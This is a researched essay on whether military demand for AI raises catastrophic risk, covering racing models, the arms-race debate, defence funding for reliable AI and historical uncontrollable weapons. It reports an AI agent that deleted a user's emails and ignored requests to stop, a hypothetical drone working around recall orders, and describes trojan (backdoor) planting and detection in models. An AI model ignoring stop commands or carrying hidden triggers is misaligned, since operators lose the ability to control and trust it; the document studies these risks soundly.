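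Armstrong's scale can show how much enmity this choice requires. Suppose victory is worth 1, extinction 0 and defeat 1 − *e*, and arming brings certain victory unless control fails. Arming is then worth 0.9, and holding back is worth 0.01 + 0.99(1 − *e*), or 1 − 0.99*e*, so arming is better whenever enmity exceeds about 0.1. A leader would hold back only if he thought defeat was at least about nine-tenths as good as victory.

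This depends heavily on the 99 per cent. If holding back carried only a 20 per cent chance of defeat, enmity would have to exceed 0.5. Fear of a rival's progress can therefore do as much damage as hatred of the rival, and such fear may be exaggerated. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that nobody knows how much AI weapons will change a battle. They warn that policymakers may overestimate the effect to avoid investing too little, and that rivals may then do the same. The calculation also counts extinction only as a loss to the leader's own side, although people in neutral countries would die too.

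Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in a state's own interest. They say supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In their view, this overestimates the value of winning, underestimates the risks, and overlooks that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If one state's restraint would slow the other down, the case for racing is much weaker. But it is hard to predict how a rival would respond, and a government that wrongly expects its restraint to be matched cannot easily catch up.

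### Why arming AI makes any flaw worse

Military demand could also make AI more dangerous even if no one rushed. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the damage a rogue AI could do depends on how much power it has, and that people give it some of that power. They conclude that deploying AI weapons without sufficient control would make any loss of control more deadly. The flaw that causes the loss of control could originate in a civilian laboratory that never intended to build a weapon.

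Suppose a company sells the same planning model to two countries, and the model has a fault that sometimes makes it carry out an order that has been cancelled. One country uses it only to schedule supply lorries. The other also lets it assign targets to 10,000 armed drones. The fault is equally likely to appear in both countries, but in the first it sends lorries to the wrong depot, and in the second it may kill thousands of people.

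Armies have long owned terrible weapons, but a faulty program cannot drive a tank that needs a human crew unless it deceives or persuades the crew. A crewless tank removes that obstacle, just as it removes the soldiers who might refuse to take part in a coup. A faulty system could also take over a weapon that another system controls, since Hendrycks and colleagues note that cyberattacks could hijack AI weapons.

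Automatic retaliation could let a fault in one country's system set off another's. Hendrycks and colleagues cite MonsterMind, a program that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Some suggested it might one day strike back without human involvement. If several countries had such systems, one false alarm could start a war before anybody had time to intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents." In a story they tell to illustrate the danger, officials on every side would prefer less automation but do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

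The argument is weaker for the most capable systems. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that a sufficiently advanced rogue AI could steal money, hire people to protect its hardware or design pathogens, and such a system would not need an army's drones. Arming AI adds most to the danger from less capable systems, which could misuse weapons already under their control but could not obtain their own. The danger also depends on how armies connect their weapons, because a faulty program elsewhere could seize much less if a drone swarm had a separate network and a working recall signal.

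### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Armstrong and Hendrycks both write of an AI "arms race", and politicians have used the phrase too. Carnegie Endowment (2019) reports that Andrew Yang, then a US presidential candidate, said in a debate that the United States was potentially losing an AI arms race to China. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) argues that no such race exists. Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

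One of Scharre's objections is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He expects its civilian uses to matter more to national power over the long term. His other objection concerns military spending. The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, caused by the rivalry itself. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

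He still held this view in October 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the competition was clearly not an arms race in the precise academic sense. Rodriguez, who interviewed him, summarises his view as an "adoption competition" in which AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. The interview preceded the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memorandum, which calls for faster adoption.

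A small item in the budget can grow very fast, but Wallace's test concerns total military spending. An item that makes up 1 per cent of the budget would add only about one percentage point to overall growth even if it doubled within a year. Scharre's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that AI is driving an arms race in Wallace's sense. It is weaker against the racing models, which do not include military budgets. Those models require only rivals who want to be first and who can get there sooner by taking fewer precautions.

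Scharre accepts much of this. He prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for cases where one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much. Scharre thinks automation could spread in the same way, because each army has to react as fast as the other, and he does call this an "arms race in speed". In 2016 Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked how the United States would respond if competitors turned to "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even if those decisions were bad.

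Scharre also concedes that competition could cause a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces field AI before they have finished testing it. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilting-rotor aircraft whose four crashes during development killed 30 US service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

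The Osprey is good evidence that armed forces cut tests short, but not that foreign rivalry makes them do it, since the deadline the manager mentioned was about funding. Haste can come from budgets and careers as well as from enemies, so better relations with China might remove only part of it. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent haste either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

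Armed forces are also used to accidents. Scharre reports that between 2006 and 2020 more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war, almost a third of all deaths in the service. An institution that expects some fatal accidents even in peacetime may be more willing than an airline to accept an unreliable new machine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that rapidly militarising general-purpose AI models creates incentives to deploy them prematurely, especially in classified projects. In their example, engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, and it then performs poorly in the tropics.

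In the October 2025 interview, Scharre worried that the Chinese military might take more risks in testing because it feels behind the United States. He also described Chinese officers as sceptical of AI and keen to keep control of it, so his worry is about how they might act under pressure or on orders from above. The behaviour he feared resembles what the players did in the 2026 experiment.

Scharre thinks that loose talk of an arms race is itself dangerous. In an article that CNAS (2019) excerpts, he argued that each country was in less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems. He told TIME that accidents with weaponised AI "will happen", and admitted that his concern about them was a minority view among national-security experts, who tend to put staying ahead of competitors first.

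## The view that military demand makes a dangerous system less likely

Scharre fears that armed forces will field AI too early, but he also gives a reason to trust them. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he writes that militaries will need rules for AI because they want their weapons to work as intended in battle. If he is right, an army is the customer least likely to accept an AI that might escape its owner's control, and developers who want to sell to it should have reason to build systems that people can command.

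People who think military demand lowers the risk, or at least does not raise it, also argue that democracies that refuse to build military AI only let their rivals build it first, and that an AI clever enough to destroy humanity could do so without an army's weapons. Each claim depends on a different fact, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### What a commander wants from a weapon

Horowitz, who ran the experiments on automated nuclear threats with Schwartz, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. He made the argument from control in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider: "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries." An unreliable or unsafe weapon does not work well, almost by definition, and the soldiers who depend on it may die when it fails. Its errors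 are also harder to undo than a reference invented by an office worker's chatbot, because a missile cannot be taken back once fired.

The US Army had such a failure in Iraq in 2003, when its Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. People took part in both decisions to fire, but automation contributed to their misunderstanding of how the system worked. Scharre reports that after the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. The military gave up an important weapon because it no longer trusted the system, as the argument from control predicts. But the army discovered the problem only after the Patriot had fired on its own side on the battlefield.

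Horowitz adds that about 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a ship's rapid-fire gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are approaching. He is not very worried about a rogue American drone swarm, because armed forces are cautious about new weapons and a person accountable for the result would have to activate the swarm. He allows that some other countries' militaries may deserve more concern.

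Serving officers describe similar caution. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads US Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that the command was building a workforce of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to run, defend and attack networks. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), his staff decide for each task whether an agent may do it alone, and they give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. For now, a human remains involved in all of the work.

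The Army also wants agents that detect and repel intruders automatically, and more than 100 companies or teams sent in proposals. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), an Army official explains why these agents have to be secure: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." An enemy who took over the agents would already be inside the Army's networks, so the Army has a selfish reason to pay for agents that nobody can turn against it.

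### Defence money for reliable AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services, fund much research of this kind.

In 2020 IARPA began a programme called TrojAI to find trojans, hidden flaws that someone plants in a model and that stay dormant until a trigger appears. IARPA (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates possible soldiers from civilians by looking for military fatigues. If the trigger were, say, a yellow armband, enemy troops could put on armbands and pass as civilians. Ordinary tests would miss the flaw unless someone in the test pictures wore a yellow armband.

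*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways of finding a trojan in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works much less well on large models, where the traces of a trojan become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour. For the soldier classifier, it would search for one small change that makes the classifier label soldiers as civilians across many pictures, and such a change would probably be the trigger. This takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

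The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. A model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass they usually stand on, and an enemy can exploit this shortcut much as he would a trojan. Reese and colleagues therefore think some of their methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws. CNAS (2026) likewise finds that many tools for detecting and limiting enemy tampering also apply to misalignment. This is good evidence that military spending on security has wider benefits. However, CNAS adds that misalignment can arise without an enemy and may get worse as systems become more capable.

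TrojAI did not achieve its goal. Defenders still cannot be certain that a model is clean after they remove a trojan. Reese and colleagues call large language models, which power chatbots such as Claude, a "security crisis" because they accept too many possible inputs for the older search methods to handle.

DARPA is working on misalignment more directly. Its *DICE* programme, announced in April 2026, aims to find ways for groups of AI agents to carry out long missions without a central controller. The groups must stay in line with "commander's intent" and withstand "rogue" agents that develop misaligned goals, such as a drone that learns to work around recall orders. DARPA tests the programme's methods only in simulation. Another DARPA project would place AI agents in a simulated market to see whether they adapt, collaborate or deceive.

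DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a larger effort that DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced in June 2026. The effort will pay universities to work on 15 problems in three areas: understanding how a model reaches its decisions, keeping its behaviour within limits that people can verify, and making it withstand deliberate attack. DARPA says that many of the AI problems most important to national security get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use. If so, military demand is paying for safety work that the market would neglect.

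*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* lists budgets of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. These budgets are a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. But if a project produced a method that worked, every developer could adopt it at little cost, so the budget is a poor measure of the possible benefit.

### An obedient system is not necessarily a harmless one

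Scharre mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent quickly deleted her emails and ignored her requests to stop. An officer trying to recall a drone swarm after a ceasefire could face the same problem. Both the researcher and the officer need a system that works out what its instructions mean, follows them in situations its designers did not foresee, and stops on command. They also need to know if it is deceiving them.

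The developers of the email assistant and of the swarm could therefore use much the same methods. They could reward the behaviour that human raters prefer, examine the network for signs of deception, and test it with misleading inputs. But they would reward different behaviour. The assistant's raters would mark it down for helping someone plan a killing, while the swarm's raters would mark it down for sparing a tank that it should have destroyed, and would probably treat an unexpected refusal as a malfunction.

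Under DARPA's standard of "commander's intent", the commander decides what the intent is. An agent that refused an unlawful order would be misbehaving by this standard, unless its builders had also trained it to follow the law. Making agents follow the commander's intent would therefore help prevent a weapon that its operators cannot stop, but not one turned against a country's own people.

Horowitz relies on the law to deal with this. American commanders have a legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to keep harm to civilians in proportion, whether they use a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. Schneider asked him what good that duty would do if a secretary of war told commanders to kill everybody aboard a boat. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with the Pentagon's respect for the law, and in theory a reason not to do business with it at all, but not an argument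 about autonomous weapons. The distinction is fair, but it also shows that the argument from control is only a reason to expect weapons that do what commanders want, whether or not those commanders want the right things.

Even the expectation that military systems will be obedient depends on whether the people who approve them would notice a serious fault in time and suffer for ignoring it. Horowitz himself doubts that this is true of senior leaders. The procedures, training and incentives that restrain soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to these leaders, who may know little about AI and trust its advice too much. He worries more about software that recommends a course of action to them than about drones.

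Officers lower down may not act on their doubts either. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they do not trust. They may also have no good way to check those systems. When DARPA launched SABER, a programme that attacks the military's own AI to find its weaknesses, the programme's manager said that nobody had a well-developed capability to assess AI systems already on the battlefield (DARPA, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, 2025).

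Rare faults are even harder to notice. Suppose that on each mission a drone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking its own base. A commander who orders 500 missions has about a 99.5 per cent chance of never seeing such an attack and can honestly report that the drone works. An army that flies 100,000 missions has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Self-interest leads armies to fix the faults that soldiers meet every week, but a loss of control over AI would probably be more like the rare kind.

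### If democracies abstain

Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, spoke on the same panel as Eubank. He warned the Army against holding back out of fear, because "bad actors might seek to do harm" whatever policy or regulation the United States adopted. He thought it was up to the Army to give its own people the advantage of the same technology. (Pugh called this technology "super intelligence", a term the Trump administration had recently adopted for AI in general.)

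Arming first could reduce the danger in two ways. A well-defended country gives an attacker less to gain, so the attacker may never use its own AI weapons. A country far ahead can also take time to test its systems. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this second point, since tripling the lead triples the safety level the leader can maintain without being overtaken, up to complete safety.

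The leader in that model uses its whole lead for precautions because the model includes no other use for it. A real government can use the lead to get further ahead. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the National Defense University in Washington, report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thinks the Pentagon has used too little AI in the past and must now adopt it quickly across the whole department. They warn that the pressure to accelerate can make institutions less willing to evaluate systems in depth. If they are right, a government that is ahead uses part of its lead to move faster instead of taking precautions.

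A person can accept that democracies need military AI without accepting every use of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of AI-enabled mass surveillance at home and of weapons that choose whom to kill on their own. But according to Horowitz, Anthropic thinks autonomous weapons can make sense and objects only because its own models are not yet reliable enough for them.

The same reasoning appears among companies. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that some OpenAI employees wanted to supply the military so that their competitor xAI's model, Grok, would not gain an advantage.

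All this assumes that the others would go ahead anyway. That is surely true of criminals and some governments. It is less certain between two great powers, because one's programme may be the other's main reason for having one, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. A company that declines a contract also knows more about its competitors' plans than a government usually knows about a foreign army's.

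### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2023, Hendrycks thought that a race was the most likely path to extinction. He has since proposed using the rivals' fear of each other to counter such a race. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

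Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which comes from Hendrycks's own organisation, sets out the reasoning:

1. A state that builds a superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control.
2. If the state keeps control, it could undermine the security of its rivals.
3. If it loses control, the system could undermine the security of every state.
4. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they are likely to threaten the project with sabotage, for example by cyberattack, or to carry the sabotage out.
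5. The state can foresee this, and the threat alone may persuade it not to try.

Rivals can disagree about how hard AI is to control and still each have reason to sabotage the other's project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government counts a rival's domination as a loss of 80 and a superintelligence out of control as a loss of 100. Sabotage works half the time and brings a loss of 20, mostly from the risk of war. If the government thinks the rival has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, it expects to lose 82 by doing nothing, and sabotage prevents 41 of this on average. If it thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, it expects to lose 98, and sabotage prevents 49. Sabotage is worthwhile in both cases because it prevents a larger loss than the 20 it brings.

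On this view, military demand helps because intelligence services and cyber units would have to watch the rival's project and be able to break into it. However, the program used to break in could itself be a deliberately harmful AI, the kind Yampolskiy called hazardous intelligent software.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the hope of winning a safe lead. If rivals would sabotage any state that came close to dominance, no state could get far enough ahead to take its time. People who want the United States to win the race and supporters of MAIM may both speak of deterrence, but they disagree about whether any state would win.

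Critics of MAIM mainly object that states may be unable to see what they would have to stop. A government can punish a nuclear attack after it has happened, which is how nuclear deterrence works, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A data centre that trains a superintelligence may look much like one that trains a translation program, and satellite images would not reveal a discovery that makes training much cheaper. The rival can also keep copies of the model's weights in several places and start again after an attack.

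In the example above, if late detection and spare copies reduce the chance of successful sabotage from 50 to 20 per cent, sabotage prevents a loss of only 16 to 20 and is no longer worthwhile. The rival can work this out, so the threat would not deter it. Poor information could also lead a frightened government to attack a harmless project and start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage in any case, and hope that the right measures will keep the situation stable. Their prediction is plausible, but a government with a strong motive for sabotage may still lack the means. MAIM depends on whether rivals can detect a dangerous project and stop it in time, and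 inspections like those discussed in talks on AI limits would help more than a stronger will to attack.

### What a superintelligence would need

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opposes powerful AI in anyone's hands. Albergotti reports that when they shared a panel in 2025, Soares told him a superintelligent AI would not need conventional weapons to wipe out humanity. Albergotti considers this the best argument against the fear that arming AI is a step towards extinction. He adds that AI on the battlefield could save lives by taking people out of danger.

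The argument is strong for a true superintelligence, because such a system could get what it needed by the other means that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside described. Using an army's drones might save it some time, but keeping AI out of those drones would not protect anyone from it.

Arming AI can add more danger when the system is weaker, since a weaker system cannot so easily obtain weapons of its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rogue superintelligence would cause a catastrophe in 95 cases out of 100 without weapons and in 96 with them, while a weaker rogue system would do so in 1 case without weapons and in 10 with them. Arming AI then adds one percentage point to the danger from the superintelligence and nine to the danger from the weaker system. The forum post *AI and Cheap Weapons* goes further and treats the spread of powerful AI as a major security risk even when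 the models fall well short of superintelligence, partly because of autonomous drone swarms.

Soares's point therefore depends on whether the first AI to escape control is already far more capable than people. If there are several years when AI systems can run a war but can't win one against everybody, it matters a great deal what armies connect them to in those years. His point also covers only the weapons, not the money armed forces spend on making models more capable.

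Soares has also given a reason to doubt that military AI would stay reliable. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said an AI that mostly does what people want in training need not do anything like what they want once it becomes more capable. An army might test a drone's software for years, trust it with good reason, and then replace it with a much more capable version. If Soares is right, the old test results would be weak evidence of how the new version would behave.

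## Have states built weapons they could not control?

If commanders have no use for a weapon they cannot control, states should have refused to build such weapons, or given them up once they understood the danger. Seven cases since the Second World War allow a rough test of this. In each, a state had the weapon or could have tried to build it, and documents or witnesses give some evidence of what people knew about the risk. States built and kept four of the weapons: Soviet germ weapons, the Soviet nuclear command system Perimeter, the computer worm Stuxnet and the hacking tool EternalBlue. They gave up or never built the other three: American germ weapons, cobalt bombs, and the enormous hydrogen bombs Gnomon and Sundial.

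These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the four-to-three split doesn't show how common each outcome is. Accidents are better documented than quiet refusals, and secret programmes that never leaked have no public record. The reasons behind each decision are more informative, especially where two states considered the same weapon and chose differently.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

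The United States had been making biological weapons since the Second World War. In April 1969, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of the programme. He did so partly because he expected criticism of it, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, which officials from several agencies submitted on 10 November, said that a small amount of an agent could cause infection over hundreds of square miles and that its effects were hard to confine to the target. Some diseases could also spread beyond the people first infected. In the terms used for the drone swarm, all germ weapons are indiscriminate, and the contagious ones are also unstoppable. The paper added that germs take time to make people ill, so they were of little use to a commander who needed quick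 results.

On 25 November, President Nixon renounced biological warfare because of its "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Henry Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* made the decision an official order. It limited the remaining research to defensive work and required a committee of senior officials to review that research every year.

Nixon's words directly support the control argument, but he had other reasons too. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing pressure on him at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam. He also didn't need germ weapons as a threat, because he had nuclear ones. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled Nixon saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one.

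Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, later gave a reason that applies more directly to AI. The American programme was pioneering a technology that other states could copy fairly easily. The United States could already destroy a country, and had nothing to gain by making it cheap for others to do the same.

Nixon gave up biological weapons, which were hard to control, unpopular, slow and easy to copy, and he had a substitute for them. His decision shows that lack of control counts against a weapon, but not that it would have been enough to make him give up biological weapons if they had worked quickly and the United States had no substitute.

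### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

Some Soviet officers wanted to give up germ weapons for the same reasons as the Americans. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that a faction in the defence ministry thought the programme ineffective and, given Soviet nuclear strength, unnecessary. Yet between 1969 and 1971, while the Americans were closing their programme, the Soviet government decided to build a far larger one. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but it continued the programme in secret for about twenty years.

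The Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has undertaken, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Ken Alibek, who helped run it, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Alibek was a defector and had a commercial interest in his book, so the tonnages are less certain than the existence of the programme, which President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

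The files on the decision are still closed. Zilinskas reconstructs the decision from interviews with former weapons scientists and names two main promoters. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West. He seems to have cared little about weapons, but he knew what the leadership would pay for. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would support ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the remark may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, wanted to keep and enlarge it. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the defence ministry, so a small group with a stake in the decision had most of the influence over it.

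Supporters of the Soviet germ weapons programme had one main argument, which was that the Americans were cheating. Scientists in the programme had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons. Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, toured a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet military intelligence also often exaggerated American strength. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", germs or chemicals that would harm only certain populations. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet readers took it for a sign of official policy, because such an article in a Soviet journal would have been one.

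Soviet planners also considered the problem of control. The scientists Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to see war plans, but they had picked up from military colleagues the idea that contagious smallpox or plague might be used against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, because an ocean separated them from the Soviet Union. Zilinskas thinks the Marburg virus, which he treats as noncontagious, would have made more sense against China, which shared a long land border with the Soviet Union. The programme did turn Marburg into a weapon. Almost all Soviet citizens were also vaccinated against smallpox. On this reading, the planners accepted weapons they could not call back because they expected the diseases to stay far away or to spare their own side.

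They dealt with accidents the same way. In 1937 a scientist at the main laboratory infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he and two people he had infected died. The Kremlin decided the laboratory was a danger to the capital and moved it to an island. In the early 1970s, smallpox from an open-air test reached a research ship and then a port, where several people died.

The worst known accident happened in April 1979 at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax over a ceramics factory and the surrounding district. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses estimated about 105 deaths, and one article gave a figure of up to a thousand. Nobody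 can check these figures properly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

The Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. The National Security Archive describes a 1980 article in which the Soviet news agency Tass accused the Americans of spurring on the arms race. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that Western intelligence analysts had no idea that the Soviet Union was making material for biological weapons. Secrecy had thus kept out foreign inspectors and the domestic critics who might have asked about the plant's filters. The government closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved its work to Kazakhstan.

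*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the convention took effect, but says there were almost certainly several more. Political control also failed, because the defence ministry kept its biological institutes running and their work secret when Yeltsin tried to shut the programme down.

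The strongest evidence against the control argument is that the Soviet Union chose to keep biological weapons when the United States gave them up. The two countries had similar biological weapons, and both had nuclear weapons that could substitute for them.

### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

A Soviet leader in the 1980s who received a warning of American missiles had perhaps fifteen minutes to decide whether to fire back. If he waited to be sure, the attack might kill him and everyone else who could give the order. Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the Dead Hand, let him wait by making it possible to retaliate even if they were all killed.

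In *Wired* in 2009, Nicholas Thompson described how the Soviet Perimeter system worked. A senior official first had to switch it on, presumably in a crisis. It then monitored sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected them, it checked the communication links with the General Staff. As long as the links worked, it left the decision to the leadership. If the links were down, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

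According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, three officers were in the Dead Hand system's bunker when it went on duty in 1985. The system's sensors measured ground tremors, light and air pressure. On an order from the bunker, command missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which would launch even if their crews were dead. The Soviet Union had automated detecting an attack, checking whether the leaders were alive, and the final launches, but people still switched the system on and those in the bunker decided whether to fire the command missiles.

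Not everyone accepts this account. In *The Dead Hand*, Smith (2009) notes that interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility that the system could run without any human decision, while other officials doubted that it was reliable or that the military ever fully deployed it. RAND lists a false signal from the system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war, because the system could launch without orders from the national leadership. That danger exists even with officers in the bunker, since they would have little information besides the sensor readings.

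David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but that the authorities preferred to keep the officers. If so, they built most of the parts of Kahn's doomsday machine but stopped short of the machine itself. They also kept the system secret from the Americans, which would make no sense if it was meant to frighten them. Two men who had worked on Soviet nuclear command told *Wired*, in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that the system was supposed to restrain Soviet hotheads, who would feel less need to fire early if they knew that retaliation was certain. The two men had reason to describe the system favorably, but their explanation fits the secrecy.

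Perimeter is under human command until the officers act. After that, it is indiscriminate and cannot be stopped. Soviet leaders accepted the risk of a false signal because they thought it was worse to give a frightened man fifteen minutes to decide whether to launch.

### Bombs too big to use

In July 1954, Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned hardest for the hydrogen bomb, told a secret meeting of American government advisers about a design for a 10,000-megaton bomb, equal to 10 billion tons of TNT. It would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded, a 50-megaton Soviet device. Wellerstein (2012, *In Search of a Bigger Boom*) estimates that Teller's bomb could have set all of France on fire.

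In a later article republished by the History News Network, Wellerstein names two designs that Teller's laboratory at Livermore was working on. Gnomon, at 1,000 megatons, would trigger Sundial.

The advisers sat on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons. One member, Whitman, was shocked and said the bomb "would contaminate the earth." Another, Fisk, supported the laboratory's work on small weapons but wondered how much of its effort was going into the giant bomb. The chairman, Isidor Rabi, thought Teller was staging an advertising stunt. Teller may have needed the publicity, since his laboratory's only hydrogen bomb in that year's tests had failed and the commission had cancelled another. No state built Sundial or Gnomon, both of which would have been indiscriminate on a continental scale.

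Whitman's reason was about control, but Norris Bradbury, who directed the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, had given the committee a practical one. Once the United States could make three-megaton bombs that aircraft could easily deliver, he saw little military need for anything larger. He wanted the armed forces to specify what they would use. His argument would have counted against a 10,000-megaton bomb even if its fallout had been harmless.

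Five years earlier, in 1949, the same committee had advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Most of the members, including Robert Oppenheimer, then the chairman, wrote that the bomb's power had no inherent limit, that a few such bombs might spread radioactivity around the world, and that it could become "a weapon of genocide". Rabi and the physicist Enrico Fermi wrote a separate statement that called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Both countries later fielded warheads of up to 25 megatons. The warnings of 1949 and 1954 were similar. The main difference was that in 1954 hardly anyone believed the United States needed the weapon in question.

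The cobalt bomb was also a scientist's idea. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, described it on the radio in February 1950 as a warning of where weapons research was heading. Engineers would surround a hydrogen bomb with ordinary cobalt, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. Winds would carry the dust across borders, and its radiation would halve only about every five years. The bomb would be indiscriminate, and its owner could not stop the harm after it exploded.

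No state has admitted to building a cobalt bomb. British scientists used cobalt pellets in a 1957 nuclear test in Australia, but only to measure the explosion. Since 2015, press reports have suggested that Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo might carry cobalt, but nobody outside Russia has confirmed this. The apparent absence of cobalt bombs is weaker evidence for the control argument than it seems, because no public record shows a government considering a serious proposal and rejecting it. Generals may have seen no use in making land too radioactive for their own troops to enter.

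### Cyberweapons that escaped

The people who built Stuxnet tried hard to control it. The worm had to cross the air gap around Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, so they designed it to copy itself between Windows computers and through USB sticks. They also made it check what it had reached and interfere only with particular Siemens controllers that ran motors at speeds typical of uranium centrifuges. They set it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012.

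In 2010 the Stuxnet worm spread beyond its target, Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by that September, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. David Sanger of *The New York Times*, relying on unnamed officials, reported that an engineer had carried the worm out of Natanz on a laptop, and that the Americans suspected their Israeli partners of changing the code. President Obama asked whether to shut the operation down and decided to continue.

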